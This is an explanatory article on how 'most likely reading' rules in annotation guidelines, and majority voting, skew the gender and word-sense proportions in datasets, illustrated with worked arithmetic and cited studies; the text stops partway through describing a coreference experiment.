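# How choosing the most likely reading in annotation amplifies gender and word-frequency bias

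## Why annotation guidelines ask for the most likely reading

Annotators label text so that a computer program can learn from the labels. Much of that text is ambiguous, meaning that a word, sentence or reference can be interpreted in more than one way. Many projects tell their annotators to record only the most probable reading in such cases. This instruction, the most-likely rule, does little harm where the passage clearly supports one reading. Where it does not, the annotator can rely only on what is common in general, and the more common option enters the data as if the passage had stated it. An unclear word gets its most frequent sense, as counted in some reference collection of text. A person whose gender the text never gives would be labeled a man, since texts mention men more often than women.

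An annotation guideline is the set of written instructions that annotators follow, including what to do when a case is unclear. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) describe the standard process as a mapping in which the annotator uses the guideline to assign a piece of text one or more classes from a fixed set. For hate speech, the set may be just "hate" and "non-hate". The gold label is the label that a project finally stores as correct. Researchers train systems on gold labels and score the systems by how often their output matches those labels.

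This arrangement favours a single answer. Andresen, Vauth and Zinsmeister (2020) observe in *Modeling Ambiguity with Many Annotators and Self-Assessments of Annotator Certainty* that most supervised learning (training on labelled examples) assumes each item has one correct annotation. Researchers also usually take low agreement between annotators as a sign of poor data. A default for unclear cases raises agreement because two annotators who don't know the answer will both choose the default.

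### Meaning banks

The clearest published defence of the most-likely rule comes from people who build meaning banks. A meaning bank is a collection of texts, each paired with a representation of its meaning in a notation close to logic. Researchers use meaning banks to train semantic parsers, programs that turn raw text into such representations.

The most important example here is the Parallel Meaning Bank, described in *The Parallel Meaning Bank* (Abzianidze, van Noord and colleagues, 2020). A group at the University of Groningen develops it for English and for translations into Dutch, German, Italian, Chinese and Japanese. People have completely corrected or verified the "gold" items and partly corrected the "silver" items, while the "bronze" items come straight from the software. The April 2024 release contains 11,987 English gold items.

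*The First Shared Task on Discourse Representation Structure Parsing* (2020), which describes a competition for semantic parsers, uses the sample sentence "Tom isn't afraid of anything". The sentence's representation introduces an individual named "tom" and assigns that individual the concept "male". Under a negation, it then adds a state of being afraid, in which Tom would fear a second individual. That second individual has only the concept "entity". The notation therefore allows very general concepts, but the representation gives Tom a gender, and the only evidence for it is the word "Tom".

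Abzianidze and colleagues divide the work into seven layers, from splitting the text into words up to syntax and meaning. Software fills most of the layers first, and annotators correct the result. In 2020 the project had no specialised software for word sense disambiguation (deciding which dictionary sense a word has in context) or coreference resolution (deciding which expressions, such as a name and a pronoun, refer to the same entity). People annotated both layers by hand, so whatever the guideline prescribed for an unclear word went directly into the data. The project also retrains its software on its own gold layers and reuses English annotation for the translations, so a choice made once for an English sentence can recur elsewhere.

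### The argument for a single reading

In *Thirty Musts for Meaning Banking*, Bos and Abzianidze (2020) collect lessons from nearly ten years of work on the Parallel Meaning Bank and its predecessor. One of the thirty is to limit underspecification, where a representation stands for several readings without choosing among them. They give three reasons for this.

Annotation guidelines ask for the most likely reading mainly because of how parsers are trained. A statistical parser learns from examples in which someone has already chosen an analysis, and training adjusts it to score that analysis above the alternatives. Builders of treebanks, the older collections of sentences annotated with their grammatical structure, therefore gave each sentence its most plausible structure. Bos and Abzianidze argue that semantic parsing likewise needs a collection with the most likely interpretation of each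 sentence.

The second difficulty is inference. "Every visitor signed a book" can mean that all the visitors signed the same book or that each signed a different one. Only the first reading implies that one book has every visitor's signature, so a program can't directly determine whether this follows from an underspecified representation, which covers both readings. The program could work through each one separately, but a text with ten independent two-way ambiguities has 1,024 readings. Bos and Abzianidze say only that drawing correct inferences from underspecified representations is "not straightforward".

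Bos and Abzianidze's remaining reason is that ambiguities like the one about the book, which linguists call scope ambiguities, are relatively rare in ordinary text. They doubt that these cases justify a more complicated notation.

Two examples illustrate the rule. A "sleeping bag" could in principle be a bag that is asleep, but annotators should represent it as a bag designed for sleeping in. In "Tom kissed his mother", "his" could refer to someone else, but by far the most likely reading is that Tom kissed his own mother, so annotators should choose that reading.

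For sentences like these the argument is hard to fault. Nobody gains from a meaning bank that keeps open the possibility of a drowsy bag. The point about rarity is narrower than it looks, though. It concerns scope, and it gives no indication of how often ordinary text leaves a word's sense or a person's gender open. (Other researchers also dispute the premise that a system needs a single answer.)

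The official policy of the Parallel Meaning Bank project at Groningen is to aim for "the most likely interpretation for a sentence, with a minimal use of underspecification". Similarly, according to Bos and Abzianidze, annotators for the English collections Redwoods and DeepBank pick the correct or most plausible analysis from those that a hand-written grammar produces.

### The warning about bias

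Bos and Abzianidze qualify this argument. They note that ambiguities are sometimes hard to resolve, especially in isolated sentences, and that annotators may disagree about which readings are plausible. They also warn that guidelines that prefer one reading because it is statistically plausible "have the danger of introducing or even amplifying bias". Bias amplification here means that an association is stronger in the labels, or in a system's predictions, than in the data they came from.

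They give two cases, and the two do not have the same standing.

Annotators of the Parallel Meaning Bank label nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with senses from WordNet, a large lexical database of English that lists each word's senses in a numbered order. The choice is often difficult, because there is too little context or the definitions are too similar. In "Swimming is great fun", for instance, "swimming" could be the noun for the activity or a form of the verb "swim". When it is unclear which sense to pick, the project's guideline requires the higher-ranked one, which Bos and Abzianidze equate with the most frequent. Bos and Abzianidze, one of whom is a leader of the project, call this "bad" because systems for word sense disambiguation already lean towards the most frequent sense, and the rule pushes them further in that direction.

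Bos and Abzianidze report no such rule for gender. The project annotates the gender of people's names, which is mostly easy, but sometimes nobody knows the person's gender. Bos and Abzianidze point out that male pronouns and titles far outnumber female ones in text, a distribution they call "disturbing", and that "female" would therefore be the least likely choice. Choosing on that basis, they write, "only causes greater divide". They do not describe what annotators do in such cases, so the paper is not evidence that the Parallel Meaning Bank labels people of unknown gender as men.

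Bos and Abzianidze do not measure the effect in either case. Their paper is a list of recommendations and, as they state in its opening lines, has no results section. They do not count how many gold labels came from the fallback to the higher sense, or compare a parser trained with the rule to one trained without it. They offer a plausible mechanism and a first-hand report that half of it is in use.

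### Cues and base rates

"Sleeping bag" and the person of unknown gender both fall under the most-likely rule, but for different reasons. Two kinds of information can make a reading probable. A cue is evidence in the item itself, such as a pronoun or a title, that settles or narrows the reading. A base rate is how common a reading is in general, before anyone looks at the item's own cues. Probability theory combines the two in a simple way:

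odds of reading A over reading B = base-rate odds × (probability of the cues if A is right ÷ probability of the cues if B is right)

Suppose that a collection of news stories mentions two men for every woman, so that the base-rate odds are 2 to 1 for "male". A story introduces a surgeon by surname and later calls the surgeon "she". If that pronoun is a hundred times as likely for a woman as for a man, the odds become 50 to 1 for "female", and the base rate hardly matters. If the story has no pronoun and nothing else in it bears on gender, the odds stay at 2 to 1. The most likely reading is then "male", with a probability of about 67%, and an annotator who follows the rule writes "male", just as for a surgeon whom the story calls "he". Each such label is more likely right than wrong, but repeating the guess over many such items overstates the proportion of men in the data.

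Sorted this way, the examples that Bos and Abzianidze use to defend the rule are close to the safe end. The word "bag" is itself a cue, because bags do not sleep. "Tom kissed his mother" is slightly less clear. Tom is the only candidate for "his" in the sentence, which is a strong cue, but a preceding sentence about somebody else could overturn it, and without that sentence the annotator relies partly on how people generally use such pronouns. The two cases in their warning are at the other end, where the annotator has no cues left and can go only by frequency. The rule causes trouble in these cases, and the argument for a single reading supports it least there. A parser's need for one analysis per sentence is a reason to record some reading, but not evidence that the writer meant the more common one.

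Titles and names indicate a person's gender to varying degrees. "Mrs" settles it, "Tom" very nearly does, and a name that both men and women use may give little or no indication.

*An analysis of ambiguity in word sense annotations* gives partial evidence of how often context fails to settle a word's sense. It examines why more than one WordNet sense seemed to fit some words in a dataset that let annotators choose several. The primary cause was context that left the sense open. More than a third of the cases came instead from syllepsis, where a word carries two senses at once, as "lost" does in "she lost her coat and her temper". In those cases, a single label is incomplete whichever sense the annotator picks, and clearer context would not help. These proportions cover only words that had already received several senses, so they do not show how often words are unclear in ordinary text.

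### Similar instructions in other guidelines

The rule is older than the Parallel Meaning Bank. The Penn Treebank is a collection of grammatically analysed English from the University of Pennsylvania that has long been used to train parsers. Its *Bracketing Guidelines for Treebank II Style* (Bies, Ferguson and colleagues, 1995) covers sentences such as "I saw the man with the telescope", where either the man has the telescope or the speaker used it to see him. If context does not settle the meaning, annotators attach the phrase "at the more likely site", or at the higher site in the sentence structure if they cannot tell which is likelier. They also mark every other plausible site, so under this version of the rule the alternative readings stay on record.

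The marker cannot represent more complicated ambiguities. "I'll come by Tuesday", for example, can be a promise to drop in on Tuesday or to arrive no later than Tuesday. In such cases, Bies and colleagues write, annotation "proceeds according to the most likely interpretation".

Later notes for the same project's telephone conversations, which the Linguistic Data Consortium distributes, contain a blunter instruction: "when in doubt attach high". This fixed default also hides the annotator's doubt, and it presumably leaves the data with too many high attachments, but annotators apply it without asking which reading is more common. Unlike a most-likely rule, it favours the majority reading only when that reading happens to be the high attachment.

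The *RTE-5 Main Task Guidelines* (2009), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), show that a project can accept probable readings and still limit the use of base rates. Under their definition of textual entailment, a text entails a statement, H, if a human reader "would infer that H is most likely true". The inference need not be certain. "John purchased the book" entails "John paid for the book", although people can occasionally buy things without paying. But "Mary criticized the proposal" does not entail that she rejected it.

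Two further rules limit this licence. The three-way version of the task has an "unknown" label for statements that the text does not decide. Annotators must also never judge on common knowledge alone. In one example, the statement dates the first moon landing to 1969, which most readers know to be true, but the correct label is still "unknown" because the text does not support it. A similar rule for gender would have annotators leave the question open when the only argument for "male" is that men are more common in text. However, NIST does set a default for identity, under which annotators treat people mentioned in the text and in the statement as the same person unless there is clear evidence against it.

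An option to mark doubt helps only when the annotator notices an ambiguity. Bies and colleagues found about 40 uses of their ambiguity marker in the entire Wall Street Journal part of the treebank. They attribute this to the difficulty of spotting ambiguities, especially in context, and say that annotators are much more likely to attach a phrase at the most probable site and move on. Andresen and colleagues saw something similar when they collected 30 judgments on each of 960 German sentences, asking whether the sentence was about illness and how sure the annotator was. Annotators were "very certain" 81.9% of the time. In 362 judgments they were very certain and disagreed with the majority, and 17 of the 77 annotators were at least once very certain of an answer that everyone else rejected. These figures may not carry over to grammar, which is less vague than illness, but they suggest that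 some annotators will settle on one reading without realizing they have made a choice, regardless of the guideline's rule for unclear cases.

These choices are hard to find afterwards because, as Ruggeri and colleagues point out, annotators in the standard process do not report which part of the guideline they relied on for a given item. The label "male" is the same in the stored data whether the annotator relied on the title "Mr" or guessed.

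## How the rule changes the proportions in a dataset

Guesses that are invisible in any single label still show up in the totals. Suppose that a share u of the items in a dataset has no cue and that annotators label all the other items correctly. Suppose also that the commoner reading is the true one for a proportion p of the items, with or without a cue. Annotators who follow the most-likely rule give every uncued item the commoner reading, so that reading's share of the labels becomes

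(1 − u)p + u

instead of p. The excess is u(1 − p). The rarer reading should have a share of 1 − p and ends up with (1 − u)(1 − p), which means that it loses exactly the fraction u of its labels.

### One default for everyone

Suppose a collection of texts mentions 600 men and 400 women. For 200 of these people the text has no cue to gender, and they have the same 60:40 mix, with 120 men and 80 women. Annotators label the other 800 correctly, as 480 men and 320 women. They then follow the rule and label all 200 uncued people as men, which mislabels the 80 women. The dataset now contains 680 men and 320 women, or about 2.1 men for every woman, while the true ratio is 1.5 to 1.

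An alternative is to draw labels at random in proportion to the base rate. For each uncued person, the annotator could roll a ten-sided die and write "male" on a roll of one to six. On average, this mislabels 48 of the 120 men as women and 48 of the 80 women as men. The average totals therefore stay at 600 men and 400 women, though a typical draw misses them by about seven people. However, this method produces an average of 96 wrong labels, compared with 80 from labeling every uncued person male.

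The rule's error rate on uncued items is 1 − p. The error rate of random drawing is 2p(1 − p), because there are two ways to go wrong (writing "male" for a woman or "female" for a man) and each has probability p(1 − p). With p at 0.6, these rates are 40% and 48%. No other mixture beats the rule either. If annotators write the commoner reading with some probability r, their error rate is

r(1 − p) + (1 − r)p = p − r(2p − 1)

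which falls steadily as r rises, provided that p is above one half. Errors are fewest at r = 1, which is the most-likely rule, while the proportions come out right only at r = p.

Choosing the most likely reading gives each label the best chance of being correct, but it distorts the proportions in the dataset as a whole. A project manager who checks a sample of labels against the truth will find no reason to drop the rule, since any other way of guessing would get more labels wrong. The distortion affects people who use the labels together, to count something or to train a system.

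The rule distorts the proportions more when a word has more than two readings. Suppose a word has four senses that account for 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of its uses. Annotators who follow the rule on uncued cases are wrong 60% of the time, compared with 70% if they drew senses at random in those proportions, so the rule is still more accurate. But three of the four senses disappear from the labels of the uncued items, and the most common sense rises from 40% of them to 100%.

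### Defaults that depend on context

Annotators seldom assume the same gender for everybody, because other words in the sentence, such as "engineer" or "nurse", change which gender is more likely. Suppose that a dataset mentions 100 engineers, 80 of them men, and 100 nurses, 90 of them women, and that occupation is the only evidence of gender in the texts. Annotators who record the most likely reading will label every engineer a man and every nurse a woman.

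| | Actual men | Actual women | Labelled men | Labelled women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 80 | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| Nurses | 10 | 90 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 100 | 100 |

The rule does well by the usual standard of accuracy, getting only 30 of the 200 labels wrong. Labeling everyone female, the more common gender overall, would produce 90 errors. The rule also changes the overall ratio of men to women from 90:110 to 100:100, so the dataset would pass a check for gender balance. But the labels make every engineer a man and every nurse a woman. The share of men was actually 70 percentage points higher among engineers than among nurses, and the labels widen that gap to 100 points. The overall ratio hides this exaggeration because the 20 extra men among the engineers and the 10 extra women among the nurses mostly cancel out.

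Researchers who study lending discrimination face the same problem. US lenders generally may not ask applicants for credit cards or car loans about their race, so regulators have estimated it from surnames and addresses. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives a toy example with two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The rich one has 70 members of an advantaged group and 30 of a disadvantaged group, and the poor one has the reverse. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 points. An analyst who assigns each person the more probable group for their neighbourhood gets both group totals right, at 100 each, but measures approval rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

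In their other toy case, a lender favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood, but people in the rich neighbourhood still do better overall. The true gap is 10 points and the measured gap is 46. In both cases, the mistakes depend on the outcome the analyst wants to study. The disadvantaged applicants whom the analyst wrongly counts in the other group live in the rich neighbourhood, and most of them got their loans.

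Chen and colleagues also analyzed about 17 million real US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 in which applicants reported their own race. They estimated race from location alone and assigned an applicant to a group only if that group's probability exceeded a threshold. This overstated the gap in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. Lower thresholds overstated the gap less, but Chen and colleagues warn against relying on this, because the improvement came from two opposing errors that happened to offset each other. When they instead kept the probabilities and counted each applicant fractionally in every group, they understated the gap.

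### A measured case: the most probable race

The closest measurement of how the rule changes totals comes from voter files, the lists of registered voters that US campaigns and political scientists use. Many states do not publish voters' race, so commercial vendors estimate a probability for each racial or ethnic group and apply the most-likely rule, labeling each voter with the most probable group. *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2025) compared one vendor's output for 6.4 million voters in North Carolina with the race those voters had reported when they registered. It also tested other ways of turning the same probabilities into labels.

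| How voters get a label | Black share of labelled voters | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Voters' own reports | 22.7% | (the standard) |
| Most probable group | 16.3% | 84.4% |
| Random draw in proportion | 19.0% | 77.6% |
| Labels chosen jointly to match expected totals | 19.0% | 84.1% |
| Most probable group, only if at least 80% likely | 8.0% | 92.8% |

Two faults reduce the Black share. The vendor's probabilities are too low for Black voters, which lowers the share from 22.7% to 19.0%. Labelling everyone with the most probable group lowers it further, to 16.3%. Together they undercount the state's Black voters by 28.2%, and Dong and colleagues attribute 11.9 percentage points of that to the labelling rule. For Asian voters the two faults have opposite effects. The probabilities alone would overcount them by 10.8%, but applying the rule results in an undercount of about 20%.

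The ranking by accuracy agrees with the algebra. Random drawing produces the totals that the probabilities imply but makes many more individual errors. The joint method matches the same totals and loses almost no accuracy. It does this by changing labels where the top two groups are nearly tied, so it needs items whose cues differ in strength. The 200 people in the first example have no cues, so the method has no basis for choosing which labels to change. Labelling exactly 120 of them as men and 80 as women, without knowing which were which, would still produce 96 errors on average.

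Leaving out unclear cases preserves the proportions in a dataset only if those cases have the same mix of groups as the clear ones. In the last row of the table, which uses an 80% threshold, nearly a third of voters go unlabelled, and the Black share of the rest falls to 8.0% because Black voters are less likely to get a confident prediction.

The most-likely rule undercounted voters of colour in 48 of the 50 states, relative to the vendor's own probabilities. In Hawaii, where Asian voters are the largest group, and in Washington, DC, where Black voters are, the rule overcounted those groups instead. The direction of the error thus depends on which group is largest locally. Within North Carolina, the rule made mostly white counties appear even whiter, much as it made the engineers appear all male.

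Here, software applied the rule to numerical probabilities. Annotators reading text have only a rough sense of the odds and may not follow the guideline consistently, so the North Carolina percentages are weak evidence of the size of the effect in a meaning bank. They do show that the arithmetic holds in a real population with cues of every strength.

### Filling gaps in data

Statisticians face the same problem with missing survey answers, which they often impute, or fill in with plausible values. In *Imputation is not prediction*, Stef van Buuren explains why an analyst should not choose an imputation method by how well it recovers the missing values. His simulation compares filling each gap with the value a regression predicts and adding random noise to that prediction. The plain prediction comes closer to the truth, with a typical error of 0.725 against 1.025, so the noise roughly doubles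 the squared error. Yet the plain prediction, not the noisy one, biases later estimates of how the variables are related, and it also makes those estimates look more certain than they are. Similarly, random drawing of labels multiplies the rule's error rate by 2p, which approaches a doubling as p nears 1.

For variables with a fixed set of values, the counterpart of the most-likely rule is to fill every gap with the most common value. *Missing Data Imputation for Prediction* gives a theoretical argument that this cannot lead to consistent predictions, meaning predictions that approach the best possible ones as the data grow. It recommends treating "missing" as its own category, which resembles a label such as "person, gender unknown". Experiments on synthetic and partly synthetic data strongly support the recommendation, but the results on real data are inconclusive. The argument is also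 about gaps in a system's inputs, not in the gold labels it learns to predict.

### Majority voting

A project can shift its proportions in the same direction without any most-likely rule. Many projects collect several labels for each item and store the one with the most votes. Suppose that the guideline has no default, and that each of three annotators, faced with an uncued person, independently writes "male" with probability 0.6. The probability that at least two of them do so is

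0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

Of the 200 uncued people in the first example, a majority vote of three annotators would label about 130 as men, where single annotators would label 120. The probability that the majority labels an uncued person as a man rises to 0.683 with five annotators and 0.753 with eleven. Annotators are normally added to improve quality, but here they bring the dataset closer to what the most-likely rule would have produced. Real annotators share habits and assumptions, so their votes are not fully independent and the extra shift from voting may be smaller.

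The formula comes from *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008), which uses it to calculate how often a majority is correct when each annotator is correct with probability p. Voting improves accuracy if p is above one half and reduces it if p is below. The paper also notes that a majority vote discards information about uncertainty, which a soft label (one that records a probability for each reading) would keep.

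Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* that majority voting preserves the true proportions as the number of annotators grows, however rare the rarest class, if enough annotators are reliable on every class. Uncued items do not meet this condition. If annotators write "male" 60% of the time, each is right about an uncued woman only 40% of the time, and adding more of them makes the majority label more likely to be wrong.

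This would not show up in an average over the whole dataset. Across all 400 women in the first example, such an annotator is right 88% of the time, because 320 of the women have cues. But the proof also assumes that, among items with the same true label, annotators' errors are unrelated to each other. Here all the errors about women fall on the same 80 women, those without cues.

*What is the ground truth?* (2021) examines a dataset of sound recordings in which several annotators marked the sounds they heard in each file. If one annotator's mark is enough, the most common label, "adults talking", applies to 3,168 files and the rarest, "announcement jingle", to 116. Under a majority vote these figures fall to 2,401 and 8, so the common label loses about a quarter of its files and the rare one loses 93%. Some of the discarded marks were surely mistakes, so these losses overstate how many correct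 labels the vote removed. However, a method that estimates each annotator's reliability retained more labels than the majority vote in every category, which suggests that the vote did remove some correct ones.

### When the effect is small

The excess u(1 − p) is negligible if either u or 1 − p is negligible. If 2% of items lack a cue and the more common reading has a probability of 60%, its share rises by 0.8 percentage points. If 20% lack a cue but the more common reading is right 95% of the time, its share rises by one point. Most sentences like the ones about the sleeping bag and Tom's mother are cases of this kind, and a project that met only such cases could safely use the rule.

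Dong and colleagues prove a more general limit, which covers items with cues of any strength. It requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that 70% of the cases given a 70% probability turn out to be true. The overcount of any group then cannot exceed the average probability that the predictions give to wrong answers. This average is also the error rate of random drawing, so for the first example the limit is 96 people in 1,000, and the actual overcount is 80. When no item has any cue, the paper's *Supplementary Material* gives an overcount of exactly 1 − p, which matches the formula above with u set to 1. Better evidence reduces the overcount, but calibration alone does not remove it. Dong and colleagues warn in the 2024 preprint of their paper that finer categories make it worse, because they divide the population into more groups that are each seldom the most probable.

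A high p is less reassuring to someone who cares about the rarer reading. Suppose a word occurs 10,000 times, 100 of them in an unusual sense, and half the occurrences of each sense lack a cue. The rule raises the usual sense's share from 99% to 99.5%, which hardly anyone would notice, but it also removes half of the examples from which a system could learn the unusual sense. The rarer reading loses the fraction u of its labels whatever p is, so the loss is small only when u is small.

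### Base rates taken from text

All of this assumes that p is the true proportion among the uncued items. In practice, annotators go by their impression of what is common, and software developers often count mentions in text. These counts can differ greatly from the real proportions. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018) reports that women are 38.5% of managers in US labour statistics, but only 5.18% of the mentions of managers in a large resource of gender counts from text. Women are also underrepresented in the news, where they make up 26% of the people who appear as subjects or sources, according to UN Women's *half the world only a quarter of the news* (2025). That share has barely changed in 15 years.

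Suppose that a dataset mentions 100 managers without gender cues, and that their gender split matches that of managers in the US workforce. Annotators following the rule label all of them as men. Someone who estimates the split from how often texts mention male and female managers will expect about five errors, but there will be 38 or 39. A better estimate would produce the same labels, since the rule depends only on which gender is more common. A bad estimate changes the labels only if it reverses which gender is more common, as it would for an occupation in which most workers are women but most mentions are of men. The rule would then assign the wrong gender to most of the people without gender cues in that occupation.

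Random drawing is more sensitive than the rule to the estimated base rate. If that rate came from the text counts, random drawing would label about five of the 100 managers as women and make about 40 errors. It would no longer get the totals right, which is its only advantage over the rule.

The right p depends on the mix among the dataset's own uncued items, which nobody can count from the text because the text does not give the answer for those items. If the dataset consists of news stories, the news figure may be closer to the right p than labour statistics are, since the people in the stories may really be mostly men. The cued items in the same dataset are the natural substitute, but they can mislead too, since a writer may mention gender precisely when it is unexpected, as in "a woman engineer". The finished labels are a worse guide than either labour statistics or the cued items. In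 the first example, a project that took its base rate from the finished labels would start the next round of annotation at 68% men instead of 60%, because the count would include the earlier guesses.

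## How gender gets assigned when the text does not give it

The formulas for the most-likely rule assume that annotators know which gender is more common and record it whenever the text gives no cue. Few guidelines tell them to do this for gender. Cao and Daumé (2021), in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, examined the guidelines or accompanying papers of thirteen English datasets that record which expressions refer to the same entity. None explained what information annotators should use to resolve an ambiguous case. Seven had examples with relevant pronouns, and an annotator who consults those examples will mostly find men, because they contain "he" 37 times and "she" 9 times.

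Annotators and translators tend to assign unstated gender without a written rule. Annotators infer it from a name, an occupation or a scene, while translators have to choose one when the target language requires it. Some of these guesses follow base rates, and others label people male more often than the base rate justifies. The two are easy to confuse because both label too many people as men.

As before, u is the share of people without a gender cue and p is the proportion of men among them. If annotators label a proportion r of these people male, the male share of the dataset rises by u(r − p). Guessing in proportion to the base rate makes r equal to p, and a strict most-likely rule makes r equal to 1 if most of them are men. Without a rule, r can fall anywhere in between, and annotators who habitually assume that people are men can push it above p even where men are not the majority.

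### Men in text and men in the population

The value of p depends on which people are counted, and English text does not represent the population well. *Mind the GAP* (Webster, Recasens and colleagues, 2018) reports the share of feminine pronouns in datasets that researchers use for coreference resolution. It was under 20% in the training portion of OntoNotes, the largest and most widely used of them, and under 25% in the test portion. WikiCoref, a set of 30 Wikipedia articles, had 12%. Even collections of puzzle sentences written for research had 27% to 33%.

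Webster and colleagues built their own dataset, GAP ("gendered ambiguous pronouns"), from Wikipedia passages in which a pronoun could refer to either of two named people. The raw search returned nine passages with masculine pronouns for every one with a feminine pronoun, so they oversampled the feminine ones to get equal numbers. The 9:1 ratio applies to passages with two suitable names close to the pronoun, not to Wikipedia's pronouns in general.

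One reason for the imbalance is that writers choose whom to write about. Webster and colleagues report that less than 15% of Wikipedia's biographies are about women. Another reason is that pronoun counts measure mentions, and some people are mentioned much more than others. On the OntoNotes test data, Webster and colleagues scored systems on 2,091 pairs of a masculine pronoun and a name, from 403 groups of expressions that each refer to one entity, and on 1,095 feminine pairs, from 104 groups. Women thus account for 34% of the pairs but only 21% of the groups, because the average woman had about twice as many pairs as the average man. One could defend either figure as a base rate for this collection, but both are well below women's share of the population, which is about half.

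Text also refers to both real and fictional people. Webster and colleagues noticed that many of Wikipedia's feminine pronouns refer to film and television characters.

### Occupations

Readers infer gender from an occupation quickly and without trying. In reading experiments, they slow down at "she" after "engineer" and at "he" after "nurse", apparently because they have to revise a guess. These guesses are mostly well informed. People's estimates of the share of women in different occupations correlate strongly with UK government figures, although the largest errors overestimate the share of men. An annotator who relies on this knowledge is following base rates.

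People write "she" less often than their own beliefs about gender would predict. In one experiment, participants estimated that 49% of bakers are women, but other participants who continued a short story about a baker used "she" only about 30% of the time. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, participants put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning at 50–60%, but a separate group completing a sentence about the next president wrote "she" only about 10% of the time. About half of that group's answers used "they", which accounts for part of the gap. But if the remaining answers had matched people's expectations, "she" would have made up at least a quarter of all answers.

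### A male default in experiments on names

Four experiments with American participants separate the two kinds of guess more clearly. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks where researchers also hire many annotators. First, 50 people rated 90 first names from "definitely masculine" to "definitely feminine", and the experimenters chose 21 names from across the range. The ratings closely matched US birth records (correlation 0.92) and did not consistently lean towards either gender.

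New participants then read about characters whom the text called by first name ("Jordan"), last name ("Smith") or full name ("Jordan Smith"). The first two experiments used a sentence or two about everyday actions such as walking a dog. The other two used paragraph-length news stories about an achievement, which always gave the full name once before switching to one of the three forms. Participants either continued the text, which showed which pronoun they chose, or recalled each character's gender after a delay. These were the answers for characters in the last-name condition:

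| Experiment | Participants (all conditions) | "He" or male | "She" or female | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Continue a sentence | 457 | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| 2. Recall gender after short stories | 1,351 | 80% | 13% | 7% |
| 3. Continue a news story | 1,272 | 39% | 30% | 31% |
| 4. Recall gender after news stories | 1,253 | 53% | 44% | 3% |

The figures of about 80% are well above the roughly 50% of people who are men, but they do not prove that people assume men beyond any base rate. First, English speakers refer to men by surname alone more often than they do women, especially in professional settings, so a bare "Smith" is itself a slight cue. Second, readers had to give one answer. A reader who thinks Smith is 55% likely to be a man, and who always gives the likelier answer, will answer "male" every time. People could therefore give a large majority of male answers while believing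 that Smith is only slightly more likely to be a man.

The results for first names are more convincing. In all four experiments, "she" overtook "he" only once a name was somewhat feminine. If participants had simply followed each name's associations, the two pronouns would have been equally common for names in the middle of the scale, whether participants guessed in proportion to those associations or always gave the likelier answer. In the first experiment, participants still used "he" for ambiguous names that lean feminine, such as "Jackie". For ambiguous names that lean masculine, such as "Chris", they gave continuations without a gendered pronoun more readily than they used "she".

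Some people still use "he" for a person of either sex, which could explain part of the result in the first experiment. The second experiment used a direct question about gender, and the tilt toward men shrank but did not go away. Readers may also reasonably expect a person in the news to be a man, which could explain the result for the news stories but hardly for a text about somebody who makes coffee and walks a dog.

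These participants were not annotators and had no guideline to choose the most likely gender. If annotators behaved like the surname readers, with r at 0.8 and p at 0.5, and 20% of the people in a dataset had no other gender cue, the male share would rise by six percentage points. A rule to always choose male would raise it by ten, so more than half of that distortion could occur without a rule.

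Participants in the recall experiments typed their answers into an empty box, so they could write that the text hadn't specified a gender. When the text identified a person only by surname, just 7% of answers in the second experiment were neither male nor female, and these included answers such as "I don't remember". Letting readers answer that gender is unspecified does little if they don't notice that the text leaves it out.

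### Scenes in photographs

Annotators of photographs have the same problem when a person is tiny or turned away from the camera. In *REVISE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) examined gender labels in two large image collections, COCO and OpenImages. They selected people whose gender annotators probably could not see, because the person covered fewer than 1,000 pixels or face-detection software found no face. Of the images with such a person, 77% in COCO and 69% in a random subset of OpenImages had a male label. Wang and colleagues conclude that annotators seem to default to "male" when they cannot identify a person's gender.

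How often annotators defaulted to "male" varied with the setting. In outdoor sports fields and parks, they chose "male" 2.9 times as often as "female". The ratio was higher for transport scenes, at 4.2 indoors and 4.5 outdoors, and fell to 1.2 for shopping and dining. Wang and colleagues also mention an earlier finding that annotators label snowboarders as male even when a helmet and heavy clothing cover the whole body. In that case, annotators infer gender from the snow and the board instead of from an occupation.

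None of this establishes that annotators chose male more often than the base rate, because Wang and colleagues do not give the proportion of men among the clearly visible people in the same kinds of scene. If about three-quarters of the visible people on these sports fields are men, annotators who guessed in proportion would produce a ratio of 2.9 to 1 and leave the totals undistorted. Annotators who always chose the more likely gender would have produced far more extreme labels, because they would have marked every unidentifiable person as male wherever men are the majority. The test for who counts as unidentifiable is also rough, because software may find no face on a person with their back to the camera even though an annotator can still see hair and clothes.

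The gender labels for COCO images come from captions. Annotators wrote the captions without being asked for anyone's gender, and other researchers later counted an image as male if at least one caption contained "man" and none contained "woman". An annotator who typed "a man on a ski slope" for a distant figure was probably not thinking about gender, but the researchers still used such words as evidence of it.

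### Gender in labels about something else

Gender can also shape labels that are not about gender. Annotators of coreference data link each pronoun to the person it refers to. In "John and Mary visited her mother", an example Cao and Daumé discuss, most annotators will link "her" to Mary because they take Mary to be a woman and John to be a man. The stored label records only the link, not the inference from the names. If the sentence were about Liang and Aditya, an annotator who did not know Chinese or Indian names would need another basis for the choice.

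Cao and Daumé tested how much annotators rely on such inferences. They collected Wikipedia passages with one pronoun and two names to which it might refer, and asked workers on Mechanical Turk to pick the right name and state how sure they were. Different versions of the passages hid different kinds of gender information:

- Neutral pronouns ("they", "xey" or "ze") replaced "he" and "she".
- A random initial and surname replaced each name.
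- Neutral nouns replaced gendered ones, as when "sister" became "sibling".
- Titles such as "Mrs." disappeared.

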